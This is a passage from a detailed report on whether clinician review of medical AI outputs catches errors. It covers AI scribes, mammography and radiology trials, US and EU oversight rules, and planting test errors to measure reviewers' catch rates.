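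### What hospitals can borrow from aviation

Ong and colleagues, who include flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, write that a senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger pilots who followed the computer's course on their displays and lacked the confidence to fly by hand. The problem persists despite decades of reform. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 set up their automatic throttle wrongly, relied on it to control their speed, and crashed at San Francisco when the aircraft became too slow to fly. The accident was at least as much a failure of monitoring as of flying skill, so more practice at flying by hand might not have prevented it.

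Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low. Ong and colleagues propose a similar minimum of unaided work for clinicians. The colonoscopy studies offer only indirect evidence on whether regular unaided work protects skill, because neither had a group that used AI all the time. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later procedures unaided, and their detection still fell. The Japanese study also mixed aided and unaided work but found no decline.

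Unaided practice can also be riskier for patients than for airline passengers. A pilot flying by hand on a clear day has a colleague beside her and can switch the autopilot back on. A patient who has a colonoscopy on an AI-free day may leave with an adenoma that the software would have marked. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. At those rates, a hospital with one AI-free day in ten would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 1,000 patients. The difference could be close to zero for experienced doctors like those in Norway, whom the AI did not noticeably help.

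For X-rays and other stored images, a hospital can avoid this drawback by having the doctor read the image before showing her the AI's answer. The patient still gets the AI's reading, and the doctor gets practice and immediate feedback. The comparison with flying is also weak because a pilot knows at once if she has landed badly, while a doctor may not find out for years that she missed a polyp. Practice without AI may therefore increase her confidence more than her skill.

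Ong and colleagues also suggest using unaided cases to measure whether clinicians' skills are declining. This would work for a large department but not for one doctor. By the formula above, detecting a fall like the Polish one takes about 820 unaided procedures in each period. A doctor who does 500 colonoscopies a year, one in ten of them unaided, would take about 16 years to reach that number for one period. Testing her on recorded cases with known answers would be much quicker. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already regularly tests the people who grade its images.

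Another proposal is to restrict trainees' access to AI until they are competent without it. The only comparison of training methods described here, which included six doctors, is weak evidence against this. A better trial would randomly assign trainees to start with or without AI, give both groups the same total experience of working with and without it, and then test them unaided. Until then, a reasonable compromise would be to let trainees use AI but make them commit to an answer first, where the task allows it.

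Ong and colleagues also want clinicians to rehearse AI failures, as pilots rehearse emergencies. European Union rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Some eye surgeons already run drills for a rare complication of surgery, though not systematically. For AI, Ong and colleagues suggest simulated cases in which the system is wrong, along with unannounced periods without it. They base all these proposals on aviation practice, not on trials in clinicians who use AI.

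The two kinds of drill train different abilities. An unannounced break from the AI tests whether a doctor can manage without it, but she knows it is off. In ordinary review, she has to notice an error while the AI appears to be working normally. Simulated wrong answers are closer to ordinary review, but they are harder to design than a simulated cockpit emergency. Aircraft systems have published limits, such as the strongest crosswind in which pilots may use automatic landing, and they give standard warnings when something fails. A language model can be wrong about any patient, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Instructors who invent errors may therefore train doctors to spot errors unlike those the model makes. A hospital could instead build its drills from errors its own system has made, and add new ones after each software update.

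## How much time can be saved, and when should clinician review be dropped?

Most hospitals buy AI to save clinicians' time, but drills, unaided practice and careful checking all take time. Full checking can use up the saving, because AI saves time largely by letting clinicians look less. A doctor who needs four minutes to write a note might skim a finished draft in one, but if she compares every sentence with what the patient told her, she may spend most of the other three minutes as well.

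### Small savings on notes

AI scribes save less time than many of their users believe. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues) compared 1,809 clinicians who gained access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes (about 10%) on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes, and their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that some of the saved time went to other tasks, including checking documentation for accuracy.

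Most of these clinicians had chosen to have a scribe, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. But only about a third are known to have used it in at least half their visits, and those who did saved 27 minutes.

Randomised trials suggest similar savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to none. Nabla cut the time physicians spent in their notes by 9.5% relative to the group without a scribe, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits and reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes another trial, in which documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality.

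Clinicians tend to estimate larger time savings than software logs record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes as measured by software logs, or just over an hour in a five-day week, but most clinicians surveyed reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The survey also included lighter users, who should have saved less.

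Simulations can also overstate the time saved. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, an AI scribe cut primary care clinicians' documentation time by 69%, but the simulated visits were not significantly shorter.

### How carefully do clinicians check the drafts?

Time logs can't show whether a clinician saved time by typing less or by checking less, but records of edits give some indication. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) analysed 376,596 drafts from a healthcare provider in Sweden. When clinicians edited a draft, they took a median of 93 seconds. Of all the drafts, 138,196 (37%) had no recorded edits, though elsewhere the paper gives about 42%. The researchers couldn't tell whether clinicians had approved those drafts unchanged, corrected them later in the patient's record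 or thrown them away.

The editing time is a poor measure of how carefully clinicians checked the drafts. The clock ran from the first edit to the last, so it missed any reading before the first edit and included any interruptions. A doctor who read a perfect draft carefully and a doctor who approved it without reading it would leave the same record. The software makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can transfer a note, but it can't make them read the note while they wait.

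The editing data are slight evidence against growing complacency. The median editing time was 84 seconds in each clinician's first two months and about the same afterwards, and the share of unedited drafts barely changed. Clinicians who came to trust the scribe too much would probably make fewer corrections over time. But they had about five hours of training, so their habits might have changed before the first recorded note. Some of the authors work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe, although the statistical analyst does not.

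Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* measured edits in 960 notes. Physicians left 15% of the notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 2% to 69%. Specialty explains part of this variation, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors. Some physicians probably also check more closely or are fussier about wording.

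In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none. This could mean that the drafts left things out but contained little that was false. It could also mean that doctors added the points they already had in mind and paid less attention to the existing text.

The same study estimated that reading all 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that a scribe saved emergency doctors 73 seconds per patient. If those doctors had been approving notes unread, reading each note once at that pace would have used up more than half of the saving. Comparing the note with test results or with their memory of the visit would have taken longer still.

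*For the record*, a review of such tools, describes simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, almost three times the Swedish median. The simulated drafts may have been longer or worse, and people in a simulation know that someone will inspect their work. But we would also expect this gap if busy clinicians check less when they aren't being observed.

Thorough review can be very effective when errors are common. *For the record* also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers had good reason to keep looking because there were so many errors to find.

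Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that scribes move documentation work rather than remove it. An error that the doctor misses in a draft can become a problem for someone who wasn't in the room. For example, a scribe might record that the doctor ordered a test she had only considered, and a member of staff would then have to find out why no order exists. The time studies measured only the clinicians using the scribes, so they would not have counted that work.

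Preston and colleagues suggest that some clinics would do better with tools that leave the important judgements for clinicians to write. A doctor could dictate the diagnosis, doses and plan herself and let the scribe draft the history. This would save her less typing, but she would have fewer sentences to check where an error could harm the patient.

### Drafted replies

The shift from writing to reading is clearer when AI drafts replies to patients' messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who started with a blank reply spent a median of 34 seconds reading before they acted and 88 seconds writing. Those who kept at least a tenth of an AI draft spent 53 seconds reading and 74 seconds writing. Total time was almost the same, at 157 seconds with a blank reply and 153 with a draft.

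The extra 19 seconds of reading may not have been enough for a proper check. At about 240 words a minute, the speed implied by the emergency department estimate, a person can read about 76 words in that time, which leaves no time to look anything up.

Savings were also unreliable in other studies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 replies, in which access to drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made replies longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies. In clinics that tried the drafts, clinicians used few and edited nearly all of those before sending, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations,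 drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to editing work.

Many of these studies used GPT-4, and newer models probably write drafts that need less editing. But a doctor still has to read a correct draft to know it is correct, so better drafts will reduce the time she spends correcting much more than the time she spends checking.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can also make a correct output wrong. Suppose an AI gets a share e of its outputs wrong, reviewers catch and correct a share c of those errors, and they wrongly override a share w of the correct outputs. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is

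e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The left-hand term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the right-hand term is the errors that they introduce. Without review the share would be e, so review reduces the number of errors only if

ec > (1 − e)w

The table applies this to 10,000 cases with w at 0.5%. All the rates are illustrative. Clinicians' catch rate is lower for the better AI because its errors are rarer.

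| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 40% |
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 80 | 30 |
| Errors that reviewers introduce | 49 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 129 | 80 |

At 30 seconds a case, review takes 83 hours with either system. It removes 71 errors with the weaker AI, about one for every 70 minutes of work, but adds a net 30 errors with the better AI.

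Rearranging the condition gives the error rate at which review breaks even:

e = w / (c + w)

Review starts to do harm when the AI's error rate falls below about 0.8% if reviewers catch 60% of errors, or about 1.2% if they catch 40%. So the less attentive reviewers are, the higher the AI error rate at which review starts to do harm.

These totals treat all errors as equally serious, which they aren't. With the better AI, reviewers correct 20 errors and introduce 50. Review would still be worthwhile if the errors they corrected were, on average, more than 2.5 times as harmful as the ones they introduced. That could easily be true if they correct tenfold overdoses and introduce unnecessary follow-up appointments.

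The value of w matters as much as the catch rate, but researchers report it less often. In the mammography benchmark, radiologists departed from about one in five correct suggestions, which is 40 times the figure in the table. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models when people should check an AI's work, uses data from a chest X-ray experiment. In 4.9% of cases, a clinician seemed to override an AI output that agreed with the experts. The analysis leaves these cases out because they are few, which makes review look better than it is. That 4.9% is (1 − e)w, so review reduces errors overall only if reviewers correct AI errors in more than 4.9% of all cases.

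For notes and letters, w is probably close to zero, because a doctor who proofreads a correct dose rarely changes it to a wrong one. Reviewing a draft will then nearly always reduce errors, but it may not reduce them enough to justify the time. Review is much more likely to add errors when the reviewer has to repeat a difficult judgement, such as whether a shadow is a tumour.

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

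The best example of saving time while radiologists still read every scan is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the AI group, software scored the mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans.

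In the published trial results that Sánchez brings together, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists using AI found more cancers without a large increase in false alarms.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include some that readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected with AI would never have caused harm.

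The 44% saving is in the number of readings. The saving in hours may be smaller because the trial dropped only second readings of lower-scoring scans, which are probably quicker than average.

MASAI is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it does not show that the radiologists stayed vigilant. Sensitivity with AI was about 80%. If the software marked 75 of every 100 cancers and the radiologists recalled all of those women, they would have needed to find only five of the 25 unmarked cancers to reach 80, a catch rate of 20%. If it marked 65, they would have needed to find 15 of the other 35, a catch rate of 43%. The trial's result is consistent with either catch rate. Most radiologists in the AI group also knew that no colleague would read the scan after them, which may have made them more careful.

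Researchers could measure vigilance by hiding the software's scores from some radiologists and comparing how many cancers each group finds in low-scoring scans. As long as radiologists and software together find enough cancers, how they divide the work may not matter to a screening programme, but it would matter if a new scanner made the software miss more cancers and the radiologists had stopped looking for them.

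*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists who used AI in ordinary practice to look for pulmonary embolism. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans rose by 16%, while each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same scans, far fewer radiologists were reading them. Diagnosis did not slow, and patient mortality did not change.

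Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI improved the workflow without worsening outcomes. That may be right, but mortality is a crude measure of missed or needless diagnoses. Radiologists may have rejected fewer findings because they learned that the AI was usually right, because the software improved, or because they were checking less.

Follow-up scans don't settle whether the radiologists or the AI were right. When radiologists had diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not found, both agreed that there was none in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologists may have been wrong originally, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

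### Tasks without a reviewer

If clinician review takes more effort than its benefits justify, a hospital can drop it for a defined task. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that hospitals too often add AI to an existing workflow without removing any work. Clinicians then have to check the AI's risk score, acknowledge it and record whether they agree, even when the patient's condition is already clear to them. Modi wants AI to replace low-value work instead of adding more checks.

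Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, is an established example of dropping clinician review. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes and no specialist re-read the results at the point of care. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

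Suppose a clinic uses this software on 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. It would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 healthy people. An eye specialist would see everyone referred and could correct the false positives, but nobody would check the 26 missed cases. Those misses are easier to accept if the disease usually progresses slowly and people return for regular screening, or in places with too few specialists, where the alternative may be no screening at all.

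Whether normal images should be cleared without review depends heavily on how good the software is. Suppose the earlier image reader's sensitivity were raised to 99%, so that about 9,000 cleared mammograms contained one cancer. A radiologist who reread them all at 30 seconds each, roughly the pace of the faster English readers, would spend 75 hours and might well miss the cancer. If she wrongly recalled 0.5% of the healthy women, she would also send about 45 for needless tests. At the original 90% sensitivity, the same number of cleared mammograms would contain about ten cancers. If she found half of them, most people would probably consider the review worthwhile.

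In PRAIM, which used real screening data, radiologists who could not see the AI's labels found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations that it had labelled normal. A programme would miss roughly that many by leaving those examinations unread. With two readers taking 30 seconds each, finding each of those cancers would take about 70 hours of reading. Whether that time is well spent depends on what the radiologists would otherwise do. If women with symptoms are waiting weeks for a scan report, 70 hours might prevent more harm there. A programme that left the examinations unread would also have to tell women that no person had looked at their mammograms.

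### Assigning each case to a person or the AI

A hospital could let the AI decide some cases and give the rest to radiologists, instead of removing review from a whole task. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how this might work in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They hired 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

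The AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI's predicted probability was near zero or one, and reduced it when the probability was in between. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds of pneumonia, sees a shadow, and raises the odds to 3 to 1, and the AI does the same. The combined odds would be 9 to 1 if the two had relied on unrelated signs, but should stay at 3 to 1 if both were reacting to the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the estimates as independent in the second case will be too confident.

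The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate. In most cases the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist alone, partly because radiologists took longer with the AI's help. This table uses invented error rates to show how either one alone can be a better choice than the two together.

| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
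| AI confident | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| AI uncertain | 35% | 20% | 24% |

A hospital that always showed the radiologist the AI's estimate would not get the best result in either kind of case. When the AI is confident, the estimate helps her, but she still does slightly worse than the AI alone. When the AI is uncertain, she does best without seeing the estimate.

A hospital can also put a price on the radiologist's time. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses data from 159 radiologists in the experiment and adds a fixed cost whenever a case involves one. If k is that cost, measured in errors per case, the hospital chooses the smallest of

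AI's error rate

radiologist's error rate + k

error rate of radiologist with AI + k

In the table's uncertain cases, the radiologist remains the best choice unless k is above 0.15. A k of 0.15 means the hospital would accept 15 extra errors in 100 cases to save her time.

This analysis and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* both leave out the readings in which radiologists had the patient's history. This simplifies the comparison, since the AI was given only the X-ray. But the history is one of the main things a radiologist can add, so a hospital that based its rules on such data would probably give too many cases to the AI. The hospital could also give the history to a newer AI, which might again change the share of cases the AI should handle.

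The experiment has other limits as a guide to practice. A panel of five chest radiologists supplied the correct answers, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The researchers also used radiologists' readings of an ordinary mix of cases to estimate how they would perform alone. If a hospital sent radiologists only the cases with uncertain AI predictions, they would know this, and it might affect their judgement, as withheld predictions may have done in the selective prediction study.

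Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI only if radiologists' mistakes in using the AI can't be corrected. A trial could test this by teaching some radiologists to recognize when their own evidence overlaps with the AI's, and comparing their performance with that of the AI alone. If they outperformed it by enough to justify their time, the argument for removing them would be much weaker.

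### Who decides that a case is simple?

Dividing the work requires a clinical judgement about which cases are simple. The woman with the undiagnosed pulmonary embolism would seem simple from the form she filled in at home. Software could label her a routine case of pneumonia with high confidence, and she would then never see the doctor who might have asked about her leg.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues that AI works reliably on common presentations but fails on rare ones that its training data barely covered. It cites software for reading X-rays whose specificity fell sharply when researchers tested it on children's wrists, which, unlike adults' wrists, have growth plates (areas of developing tissue).

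They suggest adding a program that warns clinicians when a patient differs greatly from those in the training data. This could keep a child's X-ray away from software meant for adults. It would not help the woman with the swollen calf, because nobody has recorded the fact that makes her unusual.

Toma and Yusupov also object that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 easy scans at 30 seconds each and 20 hard ones at three minutes each, which takes 100 minutes. If AI takes the easy scans, she reads 80% fewer scans but saves only 40% of her time, and she spends the remaining hour on hard scans with no easy ones in between. If her manager still expected 100 scans in 100 minutes, she would have five hours of work to do in that time. Trainees would also see fewer normal scans, from which they learn what healthy anatomy looks like.

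However, removing easy cases could make radiologists more attentive. In the first mammography example, the 108 flagged scans contain nine cancers, or one in 12, compared with one in 100 before the AI sorted them. A radiologist who reads only those scans might miss a smaller share of the cancers in them. Researchers could test whether this outweighs the strain by randomly assigning radiologists to mixed or difficult lists and comparing their accuracy over several months.

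Toma and Yusupov estimate that diagnosis as a whole would require 50,000 to 150,000 separate programs, and that the devices regulators have cleared cover less than 1% of what is needed. This is a good argument against expecting AI to take over all of diagnosis, but it is little help in judging whether one well-tested program can read one kind of image.

The objection about simple cases is also weaker for images. A program that reads a retinal photograph has nearly all the information a specialist would use to answer the same narrow question, whereas one that sorts patients with coughs has only what someone thought to record. Dropping clinician review for the patients with coughs would remove the person most likely to discover what is missing.

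## How can regulators and hospitals find out whether clinician review works?

A hospital that keeps clinician review should find out how many of the AI's errors the review catches. The main rules in the United States and Europe call for a person who is able to review the AI's output, but none clearly calls for evidence that this person catches errors.

### What the US rules require

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't "rely primarily" on them.

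The FDA's current guidance, issued in January 2026 and not legally binding, explains how developers can meet this criterion. They should describe in plain language who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Reviewers can use this information to check a recommendation. On whether they do, the guidance says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". Such a test could show that doctors understood an explanation without showing that they would notice a wrong recommendation.

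The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission. The FDA reasons that urgency makes the bias worse because users have no time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. A tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from ordinary records may be exempt, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. The National Law Review reports that the FDA previously treated urgency mainly as a reason that software failed the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a clinician's judgement or directs it.

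But having enough time doesn't ensure that clinicians catch bad advice. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case and still did clearly worse with flawed advice. The FDA's test also depends on how urgent the decision is, not how busy the doctor is. Software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a treatment pathway can qualify for the exemption even if a doctor has to approve 60 of its recommendations in one morning.

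Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however easy it is to check. For some of these products, the FDA expects a study comparing clinicians' readings with and without the software. Such a study provides much better evidence, but it measures how well the clinician and software perform together. The Swedish screening trial showed that this joint performance can be good even when the catch rate is low.

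The FDA has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as devices, but scribes and message-drafting tools have had limited regulatory oversight, according to Angus, Khera and colleagues in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a 2025 report from a *JAMA* conference. They also find that most standards for responsible use cover safety monitoring or following procedures rather than whether patients do better.

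### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

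Awareness is a weak requirement. A manufacturer could probably meet it with a page in the manual, which is much less than the 20 hours of training the physicians in Pakistan had. The word "effectively" is more promising, because a regulator could reasonably hold that showing oversight is effective requires measuring it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the range of possible tests, from simple checklists, which would confirm that an override button exists, to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

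Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. This matters because many causes of poor checking are outside the provider's control. A provider can design a clear screen, but the hospital decides how many patients a doctor must see in a shift.

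None of this binds medical devices yet. The last of the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027, but a 2026 amendment moved the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing products. It also requires organisations only to take measures that support staff in learning about AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff knew enough.

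Article 14 may change again before 2028. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed lifting the Act's high-risk requirements from medical devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that in May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed to keep devices fully within the Act. But a separate revision of device law is still under way. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that in December 2026 the Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, which could be a chance to ask for evidence that clinician review works.

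The World Health Organization can only advise governments. In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI in health, it recommends that people remain in control of medical decisions. Its 2024 guidance covers large multi-modal models, which include today's chat systems. There it warns of automation bias and recommends that independent auditors examine widely used models after release and publish their findings. This comes closer than the 2021 guidance to asking for evidence, but auditors could examine a model thoroughly without testing the doctors who review its output.

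### The corrective role

Nicholson Price calls the job these rules give clinicians a "corrective role". According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his account, clinicians are supposed to catch errors, adjust for the particular situation and identify bias. They are well placed to adjust for the situation, since they may know about the stairs in a patient's building. Identifying bias is harder. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor who sees one plausible answer at a time has almost no way of noticing such a problem, so somebody has to compare results across hundreds of patients.

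Doctors also often lack background facts about the AI system. Price notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. He wants regulators to test how systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. Those tests would show how the AI performs alone, but a hospital that keeps its reviewers also has to find out what they add.

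### Why override rates mislead

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians change or reject. With the AI's error rate e, catch rate c and wrong-override rate w from the earlier calculation,

override rate = ec + (1 − e)w

One measured number can't reveal three unknown ones. In this invented example, two hospitals have the same override rate.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Hospital A | Hospital B |
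|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 10 | 50 |
| Errors that clinicians catch | 9 | 9 |
| Correct outputs that clinicians override | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 41 |

Hospital A has a good system and careful reviewers. Hospital B has a poor system, and most of its reviewers are probably approving outputs unread. A manager looking at the override rate would conclude that both hospitals are doing well.

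A high rate is no easier to interpret, because clinicians may be catching many errors or just changing the wording to suit their taste.

### How long it takes to measure a catch rate

To measure the catch rate directly, a hospital needs to know about the errors that reviewers missed as well as those they caught. Suppose one output in 200 is wrong and a clinician reviews 100 a week. She meets an error about once a fortnight. The usual formula for the number of errors needed to estimate a catch rate c to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

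n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / m²

Measuring a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points requires about 92 errors. A clinician who sees one error a fortnight would need 184 weeks, or three and a half years, to see that many, and the software will have changed several times by then. Someone else would also have to find every error she missed, which means independently checking all 18,400 outputs.

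If the hospital plants five errors a week among the outputs she reviews, it reaches 92 errors in 19 weeks and knows where each one is. A department of 20 doctors could reach 92 in five weeks with one planted error per doctor per week, but the result would be an average for the department and would reveal little about any one doctor.

Planting errors also changes the attention it is meant to measure. With five planted errors for every 100 real outputs, errors are about ten times as common as before, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The doctor's score will therefore probably be higher than it would have been before planting began. If planting continues, the extra alertness should help her catch real errors too. But a hospital that planted errors for 19 weeks and then stopped would be left with a score from when its doctors were more alert. Planting one error per week raises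 the error rate much less, which is another reason to pool results across a department.

### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for more than twenty years. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener raises the alarm or lets the bag through, the software displays a message saying that the weapon was a planted image and whether she caught it. She would almost never get such immediate feedback after missing a real weapon.

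Hofer and Schwaninger concluded in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) that managers who use these scores to assess individual screeners need to pool a lot of data for each person and have a large, representative library of images. Scores also have to allow for the difficulty of each image, because a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to find than a pistol lying flat.

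It is less clear that planted images make screeners better at finding real weapons. Nobody knows how many real weapons get through, so detection is usually measured with the planted images too. Undercover tests are a more independent check. ABC News reported in 2015 that investigators had got mock explosives or weapons past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the checkpoints had used planted images for years. But planted images test only one part of a screener's job. One of the fake bombs was taped to an investigator's back, where no X-ray of a bag would show it, so these results don't show that planted images are useless.

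Wolfe's experiments with bursts of frequent targets give some reason to think that planting errors could improve clinicians' review, but planted cases in breast screening had a disappointing result. No trial seems to have planted errors in an AI's output during routine care and measured whether clinicians then caught more of its real errors. For now, hospitals have more reason to plant errors to measure review than to improve it.

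### Could hospitals plant errors safely?

Planting errors to test clinicians is easiest in radiology. A hospital could take an old scan in which the AI had missed a proven cancer, give it an invented name and add it to the list of cleared scans. The radiologist never meets most of her patients, so the scan would not look odd, and no patient's care would depend on her answer. A family doctor would spot an invented patient at once because she would not remember the visit. To test her, the hospital would have to alter a draft letter about a real patient, for example by changing a dose, and stop it from being sent if she signs it.

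The obvious danger of planting errors in drafts is that the software fails to stop one from reaching a patient. Suppose 20 doctors each review 100 drafts a week for 50 weeks, one real draft in 200 is wrong, and the doctors catch 60% of errors. They would miss 200 real errors a year. If the hospital also planted five errors per doctor per week, the doctors would sign about 2,000 of those a year. If the software failed to stop one in 1,000 of the signed errors, two patients a year would get a letter that the hospital had deliberately made wrong. Planting would have to raise the catch rate by only 0.4 percentage points to prevent as many errors as it caused, but nobody has shown that it would raise the rate at all.

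A hospital that only wanted to measure the catch rate could run far less risk. If it planted one error per week for each of 20 doctors, it would plant 100 errors in five weeks, and the doctors would sign about 40 of them. The hospital could also exclude urgent prescriptions and any error that could kill a patient. The software should reveal each planted error as soon as the doctor has decided, so that she doesn't call a pharmacist about it or remember the false dose when she next sees the patient.

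Secretly planting errors in the AI's outputs would deceive staff, and those who found out would have good reason to distrust the hospital's other data. The hospital can avoid most of the deception by telling staff in advance that some outputs contain planted errors, without saying which. The warning may also make staff more careful, which would distort the measurement slightly but wouldn't harm patients. The hospital should tell patients too, because the altered drafts are about them.

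If each planted case takes a minute to review, five a week add five minutes to a doctor's work. Preparing them takes longer, because a clinician has to make each one plausible and confirm that it is wrong. As with training drills, the AI's own past mistakes are the best source of cases.

The most serious objection is that managers will use the scores to discipline people. This would be unpopular, and with small samples it would also be unfair. If 20 doctors all have a true catch rate of 60% and each sees 20 planted errors, about one of them will catch eight or fewer by chance. A manager who saw a score of 40% might well send that doctor for retraining. The scores could also be used in a lawsuit. A hospital would do better to give doctors their own results privately and report only the department's average, at least until each doctor has seen about a hundred planted errors.

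Doctors who fear a low score can also protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly doubtful. This would raise both the catch rate and w, so a hospital that plants errors should have someone check a sample of the outputs that doctors changed.

### Checks that don't depend on the reviewer

Planted errors show how reviewers respond to known kinds of mistakes. They can't reveal kinds that nobody has thought of, so a hospital also needs an auditor to check a random sample of real outputs. The auditor should compare each draft with its source, such as the recording of the visit, before seeing what the doctor decided, because knowing the decision would bias the auditor's judgment.

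US federal rules already require laboratories that examine cervical smears to re-examine at least 10% of the slides that the first screener judged normal, including some from women at higher risk. The rules also limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours. No comparable federal rule limits how many AI outputs a doctor may approve in a day.

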